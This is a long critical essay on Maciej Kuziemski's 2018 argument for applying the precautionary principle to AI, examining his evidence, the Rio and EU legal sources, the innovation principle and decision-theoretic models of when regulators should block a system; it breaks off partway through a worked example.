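# Maciej Kuziemski's "A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence" (2018)

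## What does the essay argue, and is its diagnosis sound?

In "A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence", a short opinion essay published by Project Syndicate on 1 May 2018, the policy researcher Maciej Kuziemski argues that governments should apply the precautionary principle to artificial intelligence (AI). Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against a serious possible harm. Regulators knew the principle mainly from environmental and health policy.

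The essay appeared four and a half years before ChatGPT. The AI Kuziemski had in mind was "advanced predictive algorithms", systems that learn from data to score, rank or forecast.

### The author

Kuziemski was then a policy fellow at the School of Transnational Governance, part of the European University Institute in Florence. Project Syndicate's author page, *Maciej Kuziemski*, lists two more essays. He wrote in the first, Project Syndicate's *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence* (May 2017), that AI could lift the poorest billion people out of poverty or entrench injustice, depending on how people managed the change. In the full text, which Asia Times carried, he proposed several remedies, including that individuals, not large companies, should own the data they create.

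By April 2020, in *The False Promise of "Ethical AI"*, Kuziemski was calling the push for voluntary codes of conduct a euphemism for inaction and asking for enforceable rules fitted to particular contexts. *AI governance in the public sector* (2020), written with Gianluca Misuraca, studies immigration control in Canada, employment services in Poland and personalised digital services in Finland. Its theme is the double bind of governments that have to protect citizens from algorithms while using algorithms to make themselves more efficient.

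### The argument

Kuziemski argues that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but have very little about the effects of AI. He thinks scholars should fill this gap, and he divides those who study AI into two camps. "Singularitarians" are named after the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours. He says they believe that AI threatens humanity's existence but that its benefits outweigh its harms. He writes that they have money and famous backers but haven't proved that the benefits are greater. "Presentists" study the fairness, accountability and transparency of new technologies, along with effects such as job losses. He finds them unpersuasive too, but his only evidence is a magazine's comparison of 19 studies, whose forecasts of jobs destroyed worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. He concludes that neither camp offers a "serviceable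 truth".

Kuziemski then draws on the philosophy of science. Researchers on a new technology never have complete data, but they can normally use established theories to estimate the probability of adverse events and manage the risks. The exceptions are "post-normal" cases, a term he takes from Funtowicz and Ravetz. *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) used it for issues with uncertain facts, disputed values, high stakes and urgent decisions. He says AI is such a case, so policy cannot wait for science to catch up. He also complains that most AI policy in 2018 came from the Global North, sidelining the concerns of poorer countries and making dual-use technologies harder to govern, and that policymakers often neglected the environment.

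Finally, he argues that the precautionary principle already offers a way to act in such ignorance, with a basis in international and European law and a record in other fields. He replies to its critics that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that there is no harm. He gives three reasons for applying the principle to AI. First, debate would become more inclusive, and corporate interests would have less room to dominate it. Second, responsibility would shift to the makers of algorithms, partly through a requirement of explainability, the ability to tell people why an automated system reached a decision. Third, companies and governments would have to compare several options, which would make them notice neglected issues such as environmental impact.

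The second half of the essay depends on the diagnosis in the first. If experts could roughly predict what AI will do, ordinary risk management would be enough and there would be little need for precaution.

### Singularitarians and presentists

The two-camp picture is the weakest part of the diagnosis. Kuziemski names no singularitarian and cites none of their work, so readers cannot check his claim that they have failed to make their case. The view he attributes to them is also odd for people who worry about extinction. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published principles for AI. One of them is that catastrophic and existential risks call for planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact, which is not far from what Kuziemski himself wants. Dan Weld, a professor at the University of Washington, told the institute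 that he was happy to endorse the principle, since nobody should ignore a technology's risks and take no precautions, but that he was uneasy about its premise that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk.

People in the two camps also did not always see each other as rivals. In *Preventing AI apocalypse*, another Project Syndicate commentary, published in The New Times, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, suggested that some of the work on the risks of artificial general intelligence could build on policy for the narrow systems already in use. Artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical system able to match people across most kinds of thinking.

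Kuziemski treats the presentists less fairly. He describes them as students of fairness, accountability and transparency, but dismisses their research by citing job forecasts that came mostly from consultancies, industry bodies, economic institutions and a futurist. A scholar who tests whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, by contrast, is studying a system that already exists and can collect facts about it. Kuziemski's own later work belongs with this camp. By 2020 he was listing surveillance, discrimination against minorities and wrongful administrative decisions among the downsides that public authorities would understandably want to reduce. A government doesn't need a special rule for uncertainty to act on harm it can already observe. His premise of ignorance fits extinction and the future labour market much better than it fits these everyday harms, which seem to be the ones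 he cares about most.

### From 1.8 million to 2 billion jobs

The forecasts come from *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs*, a chart that MIT Technology Review published in January 2018. Kuziemski copied the range correctly, but its two ends measure different things.

The low figure comes from a press release by the research company Gartner, *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017), which predicted that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020 and create 2.3 million, a net gain of half a million. So the low end of Kuziemski's range of destroyed jobs counts only the losses in a forecast that employment would grow. Svetlana Sicular, a Gartner research vice president, complained in the release that most calamitous warnings "confuse AI with automation".

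The high figure is from the futurist Thomas Frey (2012), who announced it at a TEDx conference in Istanbul almost six years before Gartner's release. In *2 Billion Jobs to Disappear by 2030*, a post on his website Futurist Speaker, Frey explained that 2 billion was roughly half of all the jobs on the planet and that he meant it as a wake-up call. He predicted job losses in five industries. Local power grids would replace national ones, partly because of technology from two companies that he had agreed not to disclose. Driverless vehicles would replace drivers, online courses would replace teachers, 3D-printed clothes and shoes would put manufacturers out of business, and robots would replace farmers, fishermen and miners. He showed no calculation, and he estimated that the five industries together would lose "hundreds of millions" of jobs, which leaves at least half of the 2 billion unexplained.

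| | Gartner | Frey |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | December 2017 | February 2012 |
| Jobs lost | 1.8 million | 2 billion |
| Period | In 2020 | By 2030 |
| Cause | AI only | Local power grids, driverless vehicles, online courses, 3D printing, robots |
| Jobs created | 2.3 million | Examples, but no total |
| Calculation | None in the press release | None in the post |

Most of the thousandfold gap therefore comes from putting unlike quantities in one column. The phrase "19 major studies" is also an overstatement. Futurism's *Experts Answer* gives the same count for the original list, but the chart now has 18 rows from only 12 forecasters, and the consultancy Forrester supplied four of them. The magazine removed a 2013 Oxford study at its authors' request, because they had not given a number of lost jobs or a date.

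Compared more fairly, the forecasts still differ considerably, though by far less than a factor of a thousand. The consultancy McKinsey forecast between 400 million and 800 million lost jobs worldwide by 2030, so Frey's figure is two and a half to five times as high. For 2020, the World Economic Forum expected 7.1 million losses in a sample of just 15 countries, about four times Gartner's number for the entire world. The Forum also expected only 2 million new jobs, so it and Gartner disagreed even about whether employment would rise or fall. The editors at MIT Technology Review concluded that "we have no idea how many jobs will actually be lost", which is the conclusion Kuziemski needed.

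But forecasts can vary widely because the uncertainty is deep or because the forecasting is poor, and Kuziemski does not ask which. Funtowicz and Ravetz, the philosophers he draws on, offer a way to tell. They distinguish three levels of uncertainty: inexactness, which standard statistical routines can handle; unreliability, which calls for expert judgement; and the "border with ignorance", where the uncertainty cannot be remedied. They also devised a notation called NUSAP, which gives each number's unit, its spread, an assessment of its quality, and its pedigree, meaning how it was produced.

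Frey's number has almost no documented basis. Forrester's has a clearer method but relies on weak assumptions. As Quartz's *Predictions for what robots will do to the US workforce* explains, the firm's researchers divided occupations into physical, intellectual and customer-service tasks and set yearly rates at which automation would reduce them. They then assumed one new job for every 15 lost, a ratio they based on a survey of entrepreneurs. Much of the spread in the chart reflects choices like these, and a careful reader could have discounted it in 2018.

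Even after that discounting, automation's net effect on jobs remains uncertain. It destroys some jobs but also creates new tasks for people, as cash machines did for bank tellers. According to the American Economic Association's *Man vs machine* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo said their profession was still working out how the two processes interact. The association took their paper to suggest that fears of mass unemployment were overblown, "or at least very uncertain". This supports Kuziemski's premise better than the range he quoted, because it gives a reason for the uncertainty.

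The target dates of some forecasts have now passed. Forrester forecast that the United States would lose 13.9 million jobs and create 3.1 million in 2018 (the magazine calculated both numbers from percentages), but American employment rose that year. Frey had also predicted that a billion jobs would disappear worldwide by 2022, and nothing on that scale happened. The range of forecasts has therefore narrowed, because some of the highest were wrong. This offers little reassurance about the AI of the 2020s, since a failed forecast about power lines and 3D printers is a poor guide to large language models, which forecasters could hardly have considered between 2012 and 2018.

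### Serviceable truth

Kuziemski puts "serviceable truth" in quotation marks without naming its source, Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology. Jasanoff (2015), in *Serviceable Truths*, traces the phrase to her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*. She meant knowledge that passes scientific tests, supports reasoned decisions, and assures people exposed to a risk that their interests have not been sacrificed to "an impossible scientific certainty". She sees the idea in American administrative law, which requires an agency to have "substantial evidence", not certainty, when it sets a standard.

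This makes Kuziemski's claim harder to defend than he acknowledges. Jasanoff developed the concept of serviceable truth for situations where the science is incomplete, so incomplete science alone does not show that no serviceable truth exists. A regulator can learn enough about whether a credit-scoring program disadvantages some applicants without first settling how many jobs there will be in 2030.

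Kuziemski's argument fits Jasanoff's later wording better. In *Back from the Brink*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she describes serviceable truths as robust statements with "enough buy-in from both science and society" to support collective decisions. In 2018, no statement about extinction or mass unemployment had that sort of backing. Jasanoff also includes precaution in her 2015 article, which describes a "cascade of deference" from questions on which the law should largely accept scientists' claims to questions on which legal values such as accountability and justice should come first. Precaution is the third of the cascade's four stopping points, after objectivity and consensus and before subsidiarity.

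### Is AI a post-normal problem?

Kuziemski quotes the 1993 definition almost word for word. He dates the framework slightly late, since EnvJustice's *Post-normal science* (2013) says it was introduced in 1990, at the first conference of the International Society for Ecological Economics. A more revealing slip is that he writes of a post-normal "puzzle" and of "a problem" with the four features. Funtowicz and Ravetz took the word "normal" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described normal science as puzzle solving. Directly after their definition, they warn that "problem" is a less appropriate term because it suggests that a defined method will probably lead to a clear solution.

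Their scheme has two axes. Systems uncertainty is the difficulty of understanding or managing a complex reality as a whole, and decision stakes are all the costs, benefits and value commitments involved. When both are low, routine applied science is enough. At medium levels, people need the trained judgement of a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer. When *either* is high, the issue is post-normal. In a short guide to the subject, Funtowicz gives the example of sea-level rise. Its causes are highly uncertain, whole settlements are at stake, people disagree about what to save, and time to decide is running out.

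Kuziemski's diagnosis holds up because either high stakes or uncertainty is enough. AI could therefore qualify even if every job forecast agreed, so the faults in his figures weaken his diagnosis less than they first seem to. Of the four features, he supports urgency the least. He asserts that humanity cannot wait for the evidence, because by the time it comes in, the harm may be irreversible or the benefits unequal.

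That worry is fair for some systems but strange for others, because his category is too broad. "AI" covers spam filters as well as anything a singularitarian might fear, and a spam filter belongs in the applied-science corner of the diagram. *AI under great uncertainty*, a later paper on decision strategies for public policy, makes the general point that regulation should be fitted to each sector, though some features, such as being proactive, may suit several. Kuziemski moved in the same direction in his 2020 essay, where he told policymakers to give up "AI exceptionalism" and learn from how societies had adopted other technologies.

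There is a wider gap between the essay's diagnosis and its cure. Kuziemski infers from post-normality that policy cannot wait for science. Funtowicz and Ravetz agree that decisions have to come before certainty, but they keep ordinary science, which Funtowicz calls "still necessary, but no longer sufficient". They add an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in the issue joins the scientists in judging the quality of the evidence. People who live with a problem may know which data are sound, and they bring their own "extended facts", including anecdotes and informal surveys.

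Kuziemski's hope for a more inclusive debate is consistent with this, but the precautionary principle does not follow from it. An extended peer community could consult everyone about an uncertain technology and still decide to go ahead. To conclude from uncertainty that we should guard against harm, Kuziemski must also assume that mistakenly holding back a harmless system is less bad than letting a dangerous one through. He hints at this assumption when he warns of irreversible harm, but he never argues for it. He relies instead on the principle's legal standing, and how much that supports his case depends on what the law requires.

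## What does the precautionary principle require in international and European law?

Kuziemski rests most of his legal case on one sentence. He writes that the world adopted the precautionary principle in 1992 in the "United Nations Rio Convention on sustainable development" and that one of the European Union's founding treaties later incorporated it. He summarizes it as a rule that a lack of certainty cannot excuse a failure to protect human health or the environment. This account is roughly right, but his changes and omissions affect what the principle would let governments do about AI.

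### Rio and Maastricht

Kuziemski refers to Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states are to take a precautionary approach to protecting the environment "according to their capabilities". If there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", they may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

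Kuziemski's paraphrase drops both limits, so his version covers any harm, however small or temporary, and any measure, however expensive. He adds human health, though Principle 15 mentions only environmental degradation. He also leaves out the phrase about capabilities, which would have suited his complaint that AI policy neglects poorer countries.

The Declaration is also not a convention, so it does not bind states as a ratified convention would. Kuziemski may have been thinking of the climate change and biodiversity conventions of the same year, which contain similar wording. The climate convention includes both of the limits he dropped. The preamble to the biodiversity convention requires a threat of "significant reduction or loss" of biological diversity and does not mention cost-effectiveness.

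Kuziemski's chronology is half right, because European governments signed the Maastricht Treaty on 7 February 1992, four months before the Rio conference opened, but it came into force only on 1 November 1993. Its clause on precaution was originally Article 130r(2). It is now Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as the legal scholar Joanna Mazur notes in *Automated Decision-Making and the Precautionary Principle in EU Law* (2019).

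According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the principle first gained international recognition in the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. The Commission also called it a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had been more cautious in a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, when it declined to decide whether the principle had that status. Kuziemski praises precaution for its "grounding in international public law". It has that grounding in environmental treaties, but its standing outside them is less settled.

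### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 is the standard example of weak precaution, which permits cost-effective action under uncertainty. The best-known strong version came six years later. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Even stronger versions forbid an activity until scientists show that it will do no damage.

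| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement | Kuziemski's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat required | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | No threshold |
| Limit on cost | Measures must be cost-effective | None | None |
| Who must supply the proof | Not mentioned | Whoever proposes the activity | "Burden of responsibility" on creators of algorithms |
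| Participation | In Principle 10, apart from precaution | Affected parties must take part | More influence for "weaker voices" |
| Alternatives | Not mentioned, though Principle 17 requires impact assessments | The full range, including no action | "Multiple options" |

Kuziemski's three reasons for applying the principle to AI closely match the Wingspread statement, though he never mentions it. He cites the weak form of the principle as his authority but asks for things that come from the strong form.

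This matters most for the shift of responsibility. Governments can consult more people and compare more options without any precautionary principle, and the Rio Declaration deals with participation and impact assessment separately. But Principle 15 does not move the burden of proof to the maker of a product. Kuziemski could reply that he asked only for a "burden of responsibility". His one concrete example, explainability, is a milder demand than proof of safety, since a bank can explain why its program refused a loan even if the program treats applicants badly. But if he meant only explanation, he didn't need the strong form of the principle, and he should have said so.

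### The Commission's 2000 guidelines

EU practice lies somewhere between Rio and Wingspread. The Commission's 2000 Communication is guidance and does not change the treaty, but the EU's courts have largely followed it. The treaty mentions the precautionary principle only in its environmental provisions and does not define it, but the Commission argued that it also applies to human, animal and plant health. It could cite a 1998 judgment on the export ban on British beef during the "mad cow" crisis, in which the Court of Justice allowed protective measures before anyone knew whether the risk was real or how serious it was. Kuziemski's mention of human health is therefore correct for the EU, though not for Rio.

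Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as the data allow, including an account of the uncertainties. Where they can, the experts work out what might cause the harm, how severe it would be, how likely people are to be exposed and how large the overall risk is. The precautionary principle applies only if the evaluation points to a danger but the experts cannot determine the risk with enough certainty.

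Politicians then decide whether society should accept the risk. They may do nothing, or they may fund research or warn the public, both of which the European Commission counts as possible precautionary responses.

If authorities restrict something, the measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen. They may not aim for zero risk, although a total ban is sometimes the only adequate response. They must treat comparable cases alike and keep the measure consistent with their measures in similar fields where the data are complete. An AI rule could conflict with this requirement if it held a scoring program to a far higher standard than the officials the program replaced. Authorities must also weigh the advantages and disadvantages of acting against those of not acting, give health more weight than money, and review the measure as the science develops.

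The Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. Companies that want to sell drugs, pesticides or food additives need approval first, so they have to do the scientific work. For most other products, consumers and their associations must show the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Authorities may reverse this burden in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make that a general rule. Kuziemski's demand applies to "the creators of algorithms" as a class, so it goes further than EU practice. A demand limited to certain dangerous uses would fit that practice much better, and is closer to what the EU AI Act later contained.

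A deeper mismatch is that Kuziemski offers precaution as a guide "into the unknown", where facts are "scarce or non-existent", while the EU version requires some facts before it applies. It lets a government act before the science is finished, but only after someone has looked into the risk.

### How much evidence is enough?

The leading case concerns antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers had long added small doses to make animals grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, which would make some medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives, although nobody had proved the link. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

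Pfizer accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons, and it had a good argument. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined Denmark's evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee replied that it added nothing new.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002 (case T-13/99) and set a lower and an upper limit on the evidence that precaution requires. The lower limit, quoted in Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), is that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". But the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or that its effects would be serious, because the principle would have no purpose if they had to wait for the harm to appear.

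Virginiamycin fell between the two. The EU institutions could cite three scientific studies for the link, and the court regarded resistance as virtually irreversible. The institutions could also depart from their committee's advice if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. According to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a risk must involve "some probability" of the harm. Politicians were responsible for deciding what level of probability was unacceptable.

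Only some of Kuziemski's examples would clearly pass this test. An audit showing that a hiring program rejects more women than equally qualified men would easily count as more than conjecture. Thomas Frey's forecast of 2 billion lost jobs would not, because it has no calculation behind it. Human extinction would have been the hard case in 2018, because there were arguments for how it might happen but little that a scientific committee could have examined the way it examined a study on rats. A court that insisted on such evidence would have been least willing to allow precaution against the worst outcome on Kuziemski's list. This may be a flaw in the test that EU law uses, since nobody can run a trial of extinction.

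### Unfair decisions, lost jobs and concentrated power

Most of the harms that worry Kuziemski are neither environmental nor medical. Can the principle stretch to cover them?

The precautionary principle's scope has already expanded from the environment to health. The European Commission wrote that this scope depends partly on case law, which changes with social and political values. Mazur makes the most careful case for extending it further, arguing that automated decisions resemble industrial projects in the two respects that matter, because their effects are hard to foresee and can affect whole groups of people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also already borrows rights to information and impact assessments from environmental law.

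Mazur considers the borrowing incomplete. A company has to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before starting it, but must consult the people affected only "where appropriate" and need not publish the result. Mazur proposes that these assessments follow the Commission's Communication, with an open and inclusive comparison of the consequences of acting and of not acting. This is close to what Kuziemski wanted, and it requires no new principle of law. The GDPR also bears on his demand for explainability, though he does not mention the regulation. It began to apply on 25 May 2018, 24 days after his essay, and entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of certain automated decisions. Scholars dispute whether that amounts to a right to an explanation.

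Yet even Mazur is cautious about the principle itself. She thinks it might apply where automated systems affect health. Her example is a program that predicts which patients will need hospital care but might be less accurate for some ethnic groups or one sex. She thinks it goes too far to treat features of the digital world, such as network neutrality, as an environment for the law to protect.

That caution is reasonable because the EU procedure is meant for scientific questions that further research can answer, such as how much of a substance makes people ill. Research often can't settle disputes about fairness. Two people can agree on every number in an audit and still disagree about whether the outcome is unjust, so a measure meant to last until the science improves might last forever.

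Lost jobs are a poor fit too, because the same technology may create other jobs, and losing either kind harms workers. Concentrated power fits better. A company or government with enough power can block attempts to take it away, so the harm could be irreversible in the sense that Rio requires. But no scientific committee has an accepted way of measuring that risk. On balance, legislators could sensibly borrow the method for these harms, but they would have to write it into a new law, since the existing treaty gives Kuziemski no basis for applying it to them.

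The European Parliament invoked the precautionary principle for robotics and AI more than 14 months before Kuziemski did, in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017. Members passed it by more than three votes to one, according to the Parliament's procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*. They wanted these technologies to reach the market only after "appropriate safety evaluations in compliance with the precautionary principle". In an annexed voluntary code of conduct for engineers, they again linked precaution to safety and asked for precautions proportional to the level of protection.

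The resolution also discusses discrimination, the effect of automation on jobs and the danger that robotics will concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority, but in separate passages that don't mention precaution. It calls for explainability too, but as an ethical principle of transparency. So the Parliament shared most of Kuziemski's worries but applied the precautionary principle to only one of them. The resolution asked the Commission for legislation and was not itself binding. Still, it shows that his proposal was less new in Europe than his remark that AI "should be next" implies.

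### The principle's track record

Kuziemski also recommends precaution for its "track record as a framework for managing innovation". He says people have applied its central idea to problems "from public health to infant mortality", but he describes no case.

The ozone layer is the best example Kuziemski could have chosen. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, while scientists were still unsure how much damage they did. *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) treats the agreement as a model of precaution, and the European Commission lists ozone measures among those inspired by the principle. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UN estimate that action on CFCs prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

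This precaution came slowly, however. Concern about the ozone layer arose in the early 1970s, as Mégie (2006) recounts, but international rules followed only in the mid-1980s. By 1987 British scientists had found the hole over Antarctica. Governments acted without certainty, but they had a known mechanism and alarming measurements, much more than Kuziemski thinks we have for AI.

The largest collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes. Most of its cases are "false negatives", in which nobody acted on early warnings, as with leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. These cases are strong evidence that ignoring warnings can be disastrous, but weaker evidence of how well the principle works, since they describe what happened without it. The selection is also open to question. The agency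 acknowledged that most authors in the first volume had taken part in the events they described and held strong views. For example, Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs.

The second volume tried to correct for this by examining more than 80 alleged false alarms, where critics said there had been no risk to prevent. It classified only four as needless regulation, including American measures against the sweetener saccharin, but left many other cases open because the science was still unsettled.

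Genetically modified (GM) crops are the main contested case. European governments restricted them heavily, and an international protocol of January 2000 lets countries refuse imports of living modified organisms even when the science is uncertain. A passage in the agency's second volume, quoted by The Nature Institute, defends precaution as a way to avoid "a late lessons case in the making". Silvio Funtowicz, whose idea of post-normal science Kuziemski borrowed, co-wrote that volume's chapter on GM crops. Critics see the same history as proof that the principle is, in a phrase reported by the Cambridge Network, "a blunt instrument with which to bludgeon new technologies to death".

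The evidence on health has mostly favoured critics of the restrictions. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Defenders of the restrictions can answer that farmers' dependence on seed companies and the effects on wild plants and insects mattered too. In a 2003 case about Italy's suspension of foods made from GM maize, the Court of Justice held that a country could provisionally suspend such foods, but only on the basis of a risk assessment and not for purely hypothetical reasons. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a commentary on the judgment, asks in its subtitle whether both sides had won.

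AI is more like GM crops than CFCs. CFCs were a small family of chemicals with one main danger, and manufacturers could replace them. GM technology has many uses, some of them valuable, and much of the dispute is about who controls it. Precaution did not settle that dispute, and it made Europe give up whatever benefits the crops would have brought.

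## Is precaution a better default for AI than putting innovation first?

Some policymakers prefer an opposite rule, the innovation principle, because precaution can mean giving up benefits, as Europe did when it restricted GM crops. Under the mild form of this principle, lawmakers should assess and address how a measure will affect innovation. Under the strong form, new technology is allowed by default, and anyone who wants a restriction has to show that it is needed.

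Kuziemski never names an innovation principle. He mentions only the precautionary principle's unnamed "detractors", so readers have to infer his case against them from his remarks on missing evidence, irreversible harm and corporate influence. All three respond to people who would let AI develop until problems appear.

### The innovation principle in Brussels

People who wanted to put innovation first had influence in Europe at the time. On 25 April 2018, six days before Kuziemski's essay, the European Commission set out its AI strategy in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. In footnote 56, it said that it would apply the innovation principle to any new rules that AI made necessary. It was worried about falling behind. By its figures, private investment in AI in 2016 came to at most €3.2 billion in Europe and at least €12.1 billion in North America. But it also promised ethics guidelines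 and research into explainable AI, and said that public authorities had to make sure the rules protected fundamental rights.

An industry group, now called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, had promoted the innovation principle since 2013. It wanted EU institutions to "fully" assess and address the impact on innovation whenever they considered a new policy. Few people would object to assessing the impact, but "addressing" it could mean anything from recording a cost to removing every rule that slows a company down. Critics have accused corporate lobbyists of using the principle to neutralise precaution, which gives some support to Kuziemski's complaint about corporate influence. But precaution can also serve commercial interests. In 2017 a group representing New York's taxi industry urged the state to ban self-driving cars for 50 years.

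The innovation principle has had a modest effect on EU lawmaking. Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, reviewed 219 of the Commission's impact assessments from 2020 to 2025. Only 40 (18%) explicitly assessed the effects on research and innovation. The Commission's scrutiny board had reported 35% for 2017–2018. A 2019 study had criticised the principle for having no clear legal basis and no widely accepted definition, and Renda and colleagues found that study's recommendations still largely relevant.

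Advocates have tried to give the principle more weight. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, asked the Commission to make it the guideline for EU digital regulation in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025). The Commission proposed that act on 9 September 2026. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes new European Innovation Act* (2026), it focuses on innovative companies' difficulty in raising money and the lack of a common procedure for public bodies that buy research. Solving these problems might help AI companies, but it would not settle how lawmakers should weigh innovation against a possible harm.

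### The case for permission

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin make a detailed case against precaution in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written with support from the Charles Koch Institute. They do not discuss Kuziemski's essay, which appeared nine months earlier, but they attack the position he took.

Castro and McLaughlin argue that the vast majority of innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks. Markets, liability law and existing regulation can usually deal with those risks, so governments should add rules only where these fail and the potential harm is more than minor. Precaution also has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. New York, for example, required companies testing self-driving cars to do so under police supervision and to pay for the escort, and very little testing took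 place there. ITIF also blames the GDPR for a 30% fall in the market share of small online advertising firms, which could not easily afford to comply.

They draw on the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" for a general attitude rather than a new legal test. Thierer would let people experiment with new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. If problems develop, governments can deal with them later.

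The innovation-first position allows exceptions. Thierer makes one for serious harm, and ITIF accepts that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic. Much therefore depends on whether a mistake with AI, or some kinds of it, could be catastrophic too. On this question, Castro and McLaughlin offer little beyond ridicule. They dismiss Elon Musk's warnings as "nonsense" and quote a robotics executive who compared the chance of building a murderous AI to that of accidentally building a space station out of Lego. The comparison is an industry opinion with no estimate behind it. The good record of most past inventions doesn't settle the matter either, because a rare technology could still do permanent damage.

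"Deal with it later" also works only if somebody notices the harm, can trace its cause and can fix it. Job applicants rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. Castro and McLaughlin partly accept this. They want operators to check that their systems work as intended and to correct harmful results, and police to test whether facial recognition is equally accurate across races and sexes. In effect, they ask for some of the evidence that Kuziemski said was missing.

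Kuziemski would put responsibility on the creators of algorithms, while ITIF would put it on the companies and agencies that use them, because they choose the purpose and already have to obey laws such as those against discrimination. ITIF's rule suits a bank that builds its own scoring program better than a small company that rents a large model from a developer and cannot inspect how the model works.

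Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm rather than about risk, so more research could not settle it. An Illinois mother sued the amusement park company Six Flags for scanning her son's thumbprint without the written consent that state law required. ITIF thought the company should face little or no penalty because the scan had done no actual harm. Someone who thinks people have a right to control their own biometric data would say that taking it without consent was itself the harm.

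### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic problem in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), which ITIF cites. Strong precaution forbids any step that might cause serious harm, but every option carries risks, including doing nothing. A government that holds back a new drug protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Taken literally, the principle would forbid both approving the drug and refusing it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice some dangers, usually the new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

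A precaution against one risk can leave people exposed to others, and AI provides many examples. If a regulator keeps a diagnostic program out of hospitals, patients avoid its mistakes but are still exposed to mistakes by tired doctors. Even the ban on CFCs, a major success for precaution, had this problem. Manufacturers replaced them partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so governments later agreed to cut those too.

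The objection is convincing against strong precaution, but much less so against the weak form, which leaves governments free to weigh the drawbacks on both sides. Kuziemski also has a partial defence, because he wanted companies and governments to compare several options. But his favourite maxim, that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, is open to the same objection. A lack of evidence of benefit doesn't show that a technology is useless either, so a cautious regulator may be rejecting something valuable that nobody has measured yet.

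A defender of precaution can reply that wrongly restricting a technology is less bad than wrongly allowing it, because a government can lift a restriction the next year but may be unable to reverse a disaster. Sunstein himself later accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. But delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. The argument for precaution is strongest where the possible damage is too large to correct later.

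### When should a regulator block a system?

Recent work in decision theory puts the mild forms of the precautionary and innovation principles into a single model. The model uses signal detection theory, a set of methods for telling a signal from background noise.

Suppose a regulator has to block or allow an AI system without knowing whether it is safe or harmful. Tests give the system a score, x, which averages 0 for safe systems and a higher number, d, for harmful ones. In both groups, the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value of d measures how well scientists can tell the groups apart. The curves overlap heavily at d = 1 and much less at d = 3.

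Blocking is the cheaper choice on average if the score is more than L times as likely to come from a harmful system as from a safe one, where

L = (P(safe) / P(harmful)) × (extra cost of wrongly blocking / extra cost of wrongly allowing).

With these two curves, a score of x is exp(dx − d²/2) times as likely to come from a harmful system. Setting this equal to L and solving for x gives the threshold above which the regulator should block:

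x* = [ln L + d²/2] / d.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose 10% of systems are harmful. One regulator thinks missing a harmful system is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and another thinks the two mistakes are equally bad.

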